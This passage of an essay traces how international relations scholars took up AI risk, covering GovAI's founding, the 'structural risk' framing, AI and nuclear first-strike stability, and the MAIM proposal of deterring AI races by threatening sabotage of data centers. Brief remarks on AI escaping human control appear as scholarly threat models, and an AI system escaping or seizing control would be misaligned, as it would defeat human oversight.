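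Recent fellows don't seem likely to fill this gap soon. GovAI named government bodies, think tanks and companies as employers of its 2025 graduates, but no universities. Many alumni without a job in AI governance are in graduate school, so some may become professors later.

Defenders can reply that AI has advanced too quickly for academic careers. Someone who began a doctorate in 2018 might finish in 2024 and wait until after 2030 for tenure, while governments wanted advice in 2023. This is a good reason to train advisers quickly, but a weaker one for having so few professors. Some of the group's original questions, such as whether rival states could keep an agreement to limit AI, may need a scholar who can spend ten years on them without a government or company waiting for the answer.

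## How far has the wider discipline taken up AI risk?

With so few of GovAI's early members in political science departments, the wider discipline's interest in AI has depended mostly on other scholars, many of whom were already studying weapons and war. Kareem Ayoub and Kenneth Payne published "Strategy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence" in the *Journal of Strategic Studies* in 2016, the year the Yale group started. Zwetsloot's 2018 syllabus lists *Army of None*, Scharre's book on autonomous weapons, and two reports on autonomy in weapons from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. These works all appeared before the Lawfare article on structural risk.

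### Who gains military power?

Michael Horowitz, who later wrote with GovAI researchers, came to AI from the study of how armed forces adopt new technology. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), he argued that AI is less like a weapon than like electricity or the combustion engine. Its effect on military power would therefore depend heavily on how organizations used it, as the aircraft carrier's had. The British navy invented the carrier in 1918 but saw it mainly as a base for planes that would spot targets for battleships. The American and Japanese navies used carriers as mobile airfields and changed naval warfare.

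Horowitz described two ways military AI might develop, without claiming to know which was more likely. If armed forces could adapt commercial AI easily, it would spread quickly, and the first country to use it would not stay ahead for long. If the most important uses came from secret military research, or needed more computing power than most countries could afford, the leading countries would keep a larger advantage.

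Dafoe also compared AI to electricity, but he mainly wanted to know how it could lead to catastrophe, while Horowitz asked which countries would gain power. A scholar can study Horowitz's question without thinking AI especially dangerous, so an article on AI and military power doesn't necessarily show interest in AI risk. Horowitz also considered only narrow AI, which performs specific tasks, because he thought it was the kind most likely to affect armed forces over the next two decades.

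### Could AI find hidden nuclear weapons?

Nuclear strategists were closer to the idea of structural risk. Zwetsloot's syllabus includes a 2017 article by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press on technological change and counterforce, the strategy of attacking an enemy's nuclear weapons to stop it from using them. Other scholars have since asked whether AI would make such an attack easier.

*Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Trinkunas and Lin, 2026) starts its argument from strategic stability, which it defines as a condition in which rivals deter each other and have no rational incentive to escalate to nuclear use during a conflict. Each side needs a second-strike force, meaning enough weapons to survive a surprise attack and retaliate. States protect many of these weapons by hiding them in submarines or on mobile launchers.

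In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) explains how AI could weaken this protection. Drones could watch continuously for mobile launchers, and algorithms could combine the drones' images with other intelligence fast enough to track a launcher almost in real time. Sensors in narrow stretches of sea, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect passing submarines. Accurate conventional weapons could then destroy the launchers and perhaps the submarines. Fear of such an attack would create the pressure to strike first that Zwetsloot and Dafoe described.

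Faster conventional warfare could add to this pressure. Leaders who think they could lose a war before they have time to deliberate may plan to launch as soon as they are warned of an attack, or give local commanders authority in advance. They might also automate the warning system. In 1983 a Soviet system falsely reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a malfunction. An officer who trusted an AI system too much might not catch such an error. Although the false alarm would be an accident, leaders would be relying on AI for a structural reason, because faster warfare leaves them less time to decide.

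How reliable would the tracking have to be? *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a simple condition for a first strike, which *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses to compare nuclear deterrence with an AI race. Let *π* be the chance of destroying all the enemy's weapons, *V* the benefit of doing so, *D* the harm from retaliation if the strike fails, and *I* the cost of the attack itself. The attack is worthwhile only if

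*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I* > 0

If *I* is small enough to ignore, *V* must be greater than *D*(1 − *π*)/*π*. The table applies this to an imaginary enemy with 40 launchers, assuming the attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each one.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 40 | Benefit needed to justify an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.5% | 67 times the harm from retaliation |
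| 95% | 13% | 6.8 times |
| 99% | 67% | 0.49 times |
| 99.9% | 96% | 0.04 times |

An attacker that can destroy 95 percent of launchers still has little reason to strike, but the last few percentage points of reliability matter enormously. The defender can offset some of the attacker's gain by building more launchers. If the defender has 80, an attacker with a 99 percent chance of destroying each one has only a 45 percent chance of destroying them all.

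### Why the nuclear danger may be smaller

James Fearon, whose work on failed bargains supports much of the structural case, doubts that anyone could have such confidence in a first strike. In an essay for the 2025 RAND and Perry World House collection, he argued that thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could realistically test. An attacker could calculate a 99 percent chance of destroying each launcher and have no good way to check that figure. The defender could also add decoys or move its weapons at random, and even a very intelligent system could not predict random movements.

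Fearon was equally skeptical of a perfect missile defense, because a state could deliver nuclear weapons without missiles, by using underwater drones or smuggling small bombs into the enemy's cities in advance. He allowed that AI capable of highly effective mind control could defeat these measures, but he wasn't sure nuclear weapons would then be among the five biggest problems people faced.

North Korea has about 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon argued that a country that used AI to become far richer than its rivals would face the same obstacle. He therefore saw too little military advantage in developing advanced AI first to justify an intensive arms race or a preemptive attack.

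Horowitz is doubtful because armed forces have good reasons not to hand nuclear decisions to unreliable software. They want weapons that work, and their leaders want to control any decision to escalate. He expects states to take fewer risks with AI the more confident they are in their second-strike forces. This is reassuring about countries with large, well-hidden arsenals but less so about those with small or vulnerable ones, which may feel they can't wait for a human decision.

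Fearon's argument is persuasive about what a cautious attacker could know but weaker about timing, because his countermeasures take time to build. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the first Columbia-class submarine, which the United States formally began building in 2020 and expects to finish in 2031. If AI greatly accelerated military research, a threat might emerge faster than a navy could respond.

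Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist writing in the same collection, argued that stability depends on what leaders think AI can do, even if they are wrong. Fearon thought a planned first strike unlikely and worried more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack. Such a crisis is another example of the security dilemma, and an essay showing that a disarming strike is impractical helps only if both governments believe it.

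### AGI reaches security studies

Most of this work is about AI that armed forces might use for particular tasks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that IR scholars have focused overwhelmingly on such systems. They give no count, but the claim fits Horowitz's articles, since the 2026 one also leaves aside artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people.

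The RAND and Perry World House collection, published in September 2025, is an important exception. Horowitz was one of its five editors, and the contributors included Fearon and Sarah Kreps, both of whom had already taken part in GovAI events. The organizers commissioned the essays and let each contributor choose a definition of AGI.

Kreps argued that the most dangerous period would be the long and confusing one before AGI arrives, when states can't tell how capable their rivals are. She compared it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster and more open development could shorten this period. AGI might then help governments simulate a crisis and see how an opponent would interpret their actions.

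Miles Brundage thought that speed was itself the danger. He observed that AI companies used to sometimes hold back new models for many months, but now often gave outside testers only days or weeks. He predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. Kreps expected full AGI to take 15 to 30 years.

Much of their disagreement depends on whether competitors in a race can see one another's progress. Kreps assumed that governments and companies could do so through test results and computing power, though she acknowledged that a state that revealed its progress could lose out to one that didn't. If racing makes developers more secretive, her approach would create the danger Brundage fears without providing the clarity she hopes for.

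Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe addressed another part of the security dilemma, the difficulty of telling defensive preparations from offensive ones. They argued that military and civilian AI are so similar that inspectors could hardly monitor one without exposing secrets about the other. They proposed that leading states and companies form a "cartel" to make military AI recognizable, for example by requiring distinct hardware or digital watermarks. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to profitable markets, but a state that wanted to hide a military program would have reason to ignore the rules.

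Fearon, a leading theorist of war, was most concerned that AGI would help individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons, or spread propaganda that destroys trust within a society. These are mainly misuse risks, and he thought they were probably a greater danger than war between great powers.

He also wrote that he had no considered view on whether artificial agents might threaten security on their own. Mueller set aside the possibility that AI would seize control of weapons and start a war, which he thought unlikely in the near term. Rendall and colleagues consider this a serious omission. They argue that any analysis of a race to superintelligence is "drastically incomplete" if it ignores loss of control, since the winning state may not be able to use the superintelligence.

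### Deterrence by sabotage

The most disputed recent proposal for managing an AI race came from outside the discipline. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states could deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that came too close. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

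The argument starts with a state that tries to build superintelligence before anyone else. If it loses control of the system, every country is in danger, and if it keeps control, its rivals are at its mercy. They have a reason to stop the project in either case, and a state that expects this has less reason to begin.

Hendrycks and colleagues described an escalation ladder that states could climb to stop such a project:

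- Spies learn about the project by getting into its developers' phones and messages.
- Hackers or insiders secretly damage training data, models or chips.
- Open cyberattacks disable the power or cooling of data centers.
- Missiles or other weapons destroy the data centers or their power plants.
- States threaten targets unrelated to AI, or begin a wider conflict.

They thought the threat already existed, because data centers are hard to protect. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long as usual, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. They still wanted governments to maintain the arrangement by explaining what would provoke an attack, placing data centers far from cities, and allowing inspections. They also recommended agreements not to harden data centers, just as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had limited defenses that might weaken deterrence.

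The comparison with nuclear deterrence has an important flaw. A nuclear power normally threatens to retaliate if attacked, and it would know if that happened. Under MAIM, a state threatens to act because of what a rival is building, and it has to recognize the danger before the project is finished.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that deterrence of this kind requires clear red lines that states can monitor and communicate. One might be training a model with a certain level of hacking ability. Security at AI projects would also have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the models, but weak enough for rival governments to observe the work and sabotage it. That range may be narrow, and a company that improved its security for good reasons could alarm a foreign government.

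Mistakes could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose a country begins 100 large training runs in a year and only one is dangerous. A rival's spies recognize the dangerous run 90 percent of the time and mistake each ordinary one for dangerous 5 percent of the time. On average they would flag 0.9 dangerous runs and almost five ordinary ones, so about 85 percent of the sabotage would hit the wrong project. Inspections could reduce the errors, but rivals that trusted each other enough to permit them might have less need for the threat of sabotage.

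Sabotage might also achieve little. Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert attacks to Stuxnet, but Slayton estimates that Stuxnet gained the attackers very little time. A developer that lost a few months could repair the damage and improve its defenses, and the attacker would then have to decide whether to escalate further.

The higher steps are much more dangerous. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that destroying data centers would be a dramatic escalation from current US-China relations, and that most historical sabotage happened during wars. Mueller pointed out that covert attacks are hard to attribute, so a government may not know whom to punish, or might blame the wrong country.

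Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that governments need to believe in MAIM before it can work. An official who has never heard of the idea could interpret an attack on a data center as the start of a war. Hendrycks and colleagues had made much the same point more optimistically, writing that each side's readiness to sabotage must be "common knowledge". But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that an unrestrained race also risks escalation, so the danger of MAIM isn't enough reason to reject it.

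Rendall and colleagues question whether a state would carry out the threat. They think leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research. They are less confident about what would happen if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very fast, since the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. Deterrence would then be most credible very late, when a state might have little time to act.

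Fearon's essay challenges the premise behind the threat. If superintelligence can't take away a nuclear power's ability to retaliate, a rival's success is less dangerous, and there is less reason to prevent it by bombing. This objection doesn't cover the danger of a project escaping human control, but a government worried mainly about that would have to persuade its rival that its threats were not simply a way to stay ahead.

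*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* shows why people keep looking for a new kind of deterrent despite these problems. A state that waits survives in a stable nuclear standoff, but in the paper's model of an AGI race, it is dominated if the leader succeeds and shares the disaster if the leader loses control, so fear of disaster gives it less reason to hold back. MAIM is intended to add a punishment for racing, but this requires sabotage that works and doesn't start the war it was meant to prevent.

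### How much attention is the discipline paying?

Essays and articles can show that some scholars take AI risk seriously, but not how many do. Surveys are one possible measure. The Teaching, Research and International Policy (TRIP) project regularly polls IR scholars at American colleges and universities. *Snap Poll 22 Report* (Peterson, Powers and Tierney, 2025) covered world affairs, including Donald Trump's first 100 days in office. *Snap Poll 24 Report* (Entringer Garcia Blanes, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) covered the Iran war.

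These polls cover current events, so a question on AI would mainly show what scholars think of current policy, not what they study. The polls would also miss people such as Dafoe and Garfinkel, who no longer work at universities, so a growing share of the experts on a subject could work on AI without changing the results.

It is unclear whether anyone has counted the IR journal articles on AI risk, the association sections devoted to it, or the academic posts for people with expertise in it. Counting the articles should be feasible with a language model, as Torreblanca and colleagues' study of methods showed. The count would need to separate work on the dangers of AI from work on its military uses and from studies that only use AI to analyze data.

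Without such counts, the evidence consists of examples. A 2021 Routledge book on emerging technologies and international security, edited by three security scholars, included Garfinkel and Dafoe's article on the offense-defense balance. In January 2026, *Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) introduced a special issue on AI and the decision to go to war. That spring, the Texas National Security Review published Trinkunas and Lin's special collection, but of the six articles after the introduction, only Horowitz's had AI in its title. In June, Scharre and Depp's *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) covered the risks of using AI in the nuclear chain of command, which they had also written about two years earlier.

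Younger scholars have also entered the field. In *Artificial Intelligence and the US-China Balance of Power*, a doctoral dissertation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Chang (2025) described the literature on AI and strategic stability as new, conceptually imprecise and short of data. The dissertation shows that a student at a leading university could write about AI despite these problems, but one case does not show how often supervisors agree to such projects or departments hire the people who complete them.

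The funding also makes the examples harder to interpret. Donors to the RAND program behind the 2025 essays included Open Philanthropy, Longview and Jaan Tallinn, all of whom have also funded GovAI. RAND says its donors have no influence on its findings, and Fearon's conclusions give little support to the idea that AGI will overturn the nuclear order. But essays commissioned with this money show that established scholars will write about AGI when asked, and are weaker evidence that the discipline would have taken up the subject without the funding.

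A search for "structural risk" would probably miss much of this work, because security studies scholars don't seem to have widely adopted the term. They already had names for most of what it describes. Kreps wrote about the security dilemma, Brundage about competitors cutting corners, Fearon about "reciprocal fears" in a crisis, and Horowitz about strategic stability.

Hendrycks and colleagues use language closer to that of the Lawfare article. They say people could lose control of AI in three ways: structurally, as society gradually hands decisions to automated systems; intentionally, if a malicious person releases a dangerous system; or by accident. These correspond to structural, misuse and accident risk. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe governments accepting a high chance of losing control of AI because falling behind a rival seems worse. This is a structural risk by the one-agent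 test, although they discuss it under competition between states.

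## Did the framing draw these scholars in, or did they write it after they arrived?

Few security scholars use the term "structural risk", which is one reason to doubt that it brought them to AI. A better reason is that the Yale group started in 2016, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe were both already working on AI when they published the article that introduced the term on February 11, 2019.

The claim that the framing drew scholars in can mean that they entered the field because of the label itself, or because of an older idea, that competition over AI is dangerous, before anyone called it structural. It is also possible that the framing drew in hardly anyone and mainly made existing work respectable to colleagues and funders.

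### Who was there before 2019?

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model a race to build AI |
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |
| 2016 | DeepMind reveals AlphaGo, and the Yale group starts |
| 2017 | The Oxford program starts, and China publishes a national AI plan |
| May 2018 | Zwetsloot runs a two-week research camp at Yale |
| August 2018 | Dafoe's research agenda describes "AI systemic risks" |
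| February 2019 | Zwetsloot and Dafoe introduce the structural perspective |
| During 2019 | Trager, Barnhart and Kreps visit GovAI |

The founders arrived before the label existed, so it can't have brought them in. It probably didn't bring in most of their early colleagues either. Of the eleven early members and associates whose careers are best known, at least nine were working on AI or helping the group by the end of 2018. The other two, Toby Shevlane and Robert Trager, may have started later. This count can't show what happened in the field as a whole, because people known as early members are bound to have arrived early.

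The older idea of dangerous competition fits the dates better. The Yale camp focused on arms control and arms races, so the people who attended had a reason to think about competition nine months before the article appeared. But this idea doesn't explain how the group began, because Dafoe wanted to study AI before he had studied war.

The reading list from the camp shows how closely the group's interests matched those of scholars who later worked with it or wrote about AI. Zwetsloot included Trager's work on diplomacy, Fearon's on bargaining, and a paper on arming that Jane Vaynman had co-written. The problem of competition may have attracted all three to AI, or the group may have invited them because it was already reading their work in 2018.

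### Why 2016, and why these people?

AlphaGo and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* best explain the timing. In 2018, Wiblin asked Dafoe what had made people so interested in AI strategy, and Dafoe said the causes were the same as for AI safety. He told Wiblin and Harris that the book had a "huge impact" on awareness of the dangers, and that AlphaGo had a tremendous impact on awareness of how powerful AI might become. AlphaGo also prompted his own move. But most IR scholars could have read the same news in 2016, and few changed subject. AlphaGo therefore explains when Dafoe moved much better than it explains why so few others did.

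Rivalry between the United States and China can't explain the start of the Yale group, because China's AI plan came a year later. It better explains the interest that followed. By February 2019, according to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, governments had adopted nearly 20 national AI plans and held dozens of hearings, and the US Congress had created a commission on AI and national security. By then, a scholar of great-power politics had plenty of reason to notice AI without having read anything about structural risk.

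Rivalry and dangerous competition overlap, but they are different explanations for why scholars entered the field. Someone may study the rivalry to find out who will win, as some of the scholars who came through military AI did. To show that fear of competition drew a scholar in, we would need to know that the danger was what interested them.

Philanthropic funding also came before the label. Open Philanthropy had made its large grant to the Future of Humanity Institute by the end of 2018, so the Lawfare article didn't prompt it. The article acknowledges "institutional support" from OpenAI and the institute. Philanthropic money clearly allowed people to do this work full time. It is harder to say whether the money attracted them, since they may have been convinced before they were funded or won over because they needed a job.

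Personal ties best explain who came. Wiblin and Harris interviewed Dafoe shortly after he spoke at an effective altruism conference in London, where he had lunch with a table full of talented people looking for a way to contribute. Zwetsloot thanked Miles Brundage and Jade Leung for help with the 2018 reading list, and both are among the seven colleagues thanked in the Lawfare article. This overlap suggests that the framing came out of an existing circle, although acknowledgments show only who read a draft, not who recruited whom.

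One Yale student's case shows how hard it is to separate these causes. In 2018 the student used the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma to write about whether China and the United States would cooperate on AI, and credited Dafoe's seminar with introducing the subject. The student cited Bostrom on superintelligence and opened with 2017 remarks by Vladimir Putin, Elon Musk and the Chinese businessman Jack Ma about AI, power and world war. A personal tie, Bostrom's book, great-power rivalry and the fear of a race were all present before the structural label existed.

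### Economists didn't need the label

Economists are a useful comparison because they apparently took up AI sooner. Dafoe said so in 2018, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe repeated it in 2019, but the two statements aren't independent evidence because they share an author.

If he was right, scholars in a discipline could move into AI governance without first being told that AI risk was structural. Economists already studied what happens to wages when machines replace workers, and why some markets end up with a few large firms. The Lawfare article lists both among the possible harms of AI and describes them as "what we would identify as structural mechanisms" in other researchers' work. Some researchers were therefore studying structural risks before the article called them structural.

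The comparison doesn't rule out that the label helped political scientists. They may have needed more encouragement because their discipline's methods fitted the subject badly. But if methods were the main obstacle, a new name would not have removed it. In 2018, Dafoe himself advised presenting AI as a case of something the discipline already studied, which didn't require a new term either.

### Who read the article?

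If the framing had drawn many IR scholars into AI governance, one might expect them to assign the article to their students. Hendrik Schopmans included it in a 2021 seminar at the Free University of Berlin, but *The Global Politics of Artificial Intelligence* lists it as one of nine optional readings for a week on the promises and dangers of AI. The required readings that week were a chapter on superintelligence by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and an article on AI's present social effects.

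The seminar covered competition the following week, under realism. Schopmans used the "AI arms race" between the United States and China as the case and asked students why states should care about each other's AI activities. The optional readings included the 2013 race model and the review by Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding. A week later, students had to read an article on AI institutions by Cihon, Maas and Kemp. So these students did encounter work from the Oxford circle, but mostly through theories they would have studied in any IR course.

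A 2024 Massachusetts Institute of Technology course on emerging technology and security didn't assign the article, according to the reading list published by MIT OpenCourseWare. The two sessions on AI had readings on subjects including military automation, Chinese military innovation and facial recognition. In other sessions, students read Fearon on why bargains fail and an article on the offense-defense balance. They could learn most of the theory behind the structural argument without seeing the argument named.

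Two courses are far too few to represent a discipline, and lecturers may not assign a short web article even if it influenced them. Still, the article seems to have been better received by people concerned with AI safety. AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course on the subject, assigned it, and at least one person recalled learning the term there. In autumn 2025, students in another AI governance course received a specially reformatted copy of the 2022 handbook chapter in which Dafoe developed the idea further.

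Citations show a similar spread. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), a study of European law, divides AI risks into accident, misuse and structural risks, and cites the Lawfare article for the third group. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) cites both the article and Kilian's later attempt to define structural risk. Both papers use the term to sort risks, but neither shows that it led anyone to change careers.

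The term also changed as it spread. When Shah and colleagues cite the article, they describe harms that nobody intends and that develop slowly enough to leave plenty of time, in principle, to counteract them. Their examples include AI companions that distract people from real relationships and machines that leave people with less sense of achievement. A nuclear crisis fits this description less well, since leaders might have only hours to respond, although the technology behind it could take years to develop. An IR scholar who first met structural risk through these examples might not recognize it as a problem from their field.

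The idea of dangerous competition caught on without the "structural" label. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* treats "competitive dynamics" as a risk in its own right, and people can worry about that risk without calling it structural.

### What the framing probably did

The record best supports the view that the framing organized work already under way. For example, an early slide in Dafoe's 2019 presentation lists eight features that make AI hard to govern, including competitive incentives, unclear responsibility and harms spread over many people. The same eight items appear later, in the same order, as "structural sources of risk". The new heading connected the list to the accident and misuse categories that AI researchers already used, and to the distinction between structure and agency that social scientists had long used.

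It is less certain whether this made the work respectable. Zwetsloot and Dafoe were plainly trying to persuade people in AI policy that they needed social scientists, and some AI safety researchers and lawyers adopted their vocabulary. There is much less evidence that the article changed the minds of their colleagues in political science, and the largest known grant from funders came before the article. The framing may have done more to convince people working on AI that social scientists were useful than to convince social scientists that AI was worth studying.

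The evidence that the founders didn't enter the field because of the label is about as strong as historical evidence gets. The claim that the label mainly organized existing work has moderate support. Some early members plausibly joined because they feared competition, but the evidence for this is what they chose to study, which may not be why they joined. Some scholars may also have joined because of the label after 2019. First-hand accounts from IR scholars saying so are hard to find, but most academics never publish why they changed subject.

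### What would settle the question?

Interviews would be the most direct test. Before mentioning the article, a researcher could ask scholars how they came to work on AI, then check their answers against emails or grant applications from the time. The researcher should also interview IR scholars who read the article but did not take up the subject. If both groups found it equally convincing, something else must explain why only one group went on to work on AI.

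Checking citation histories would take less work. The review *Advanced AI Governance* describes the field as fairly young and increasingly organized through research agendas and syllabi, so the number of documents to search should be manageable. A scholar who cites the article in their first paper on AI may have entered the field because of it, while one who first cites it several years later probably learned the term after arriving. Neither pattern is conclusive, because people cite articles that didn't influence them and leave out ones that did.

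A comparison of entrants before and after 2019 would need a control group, such as economists. Suppose ten IR scholars a year took up AI risk before the article and 20 a year did afterward. If the number of economists also doubled, from 20 a year to 40, the article would not be needed to explain the increase in IR. If the number of economists rose only from 20 to 24, the same 20% growth would bring IR from ten entrants a year to 12, leaving eight to explain. Even those eight might have come because of the rivalry with China, which probably matters more to IR scholars than to economists. The comparison should also stop before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, which drew people to AI from almost every field.

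GovAI may already have some of the best evidence. If it kept the applications for its first Fellowship in 2019, a researcher could compare the reasons applicants gave with those in earlier applications to the Oxford group. Applicants tend to write what they think the selectors want to read, though, so some might have written enthusiastically about structural risk only because they had looked up who ran the program.
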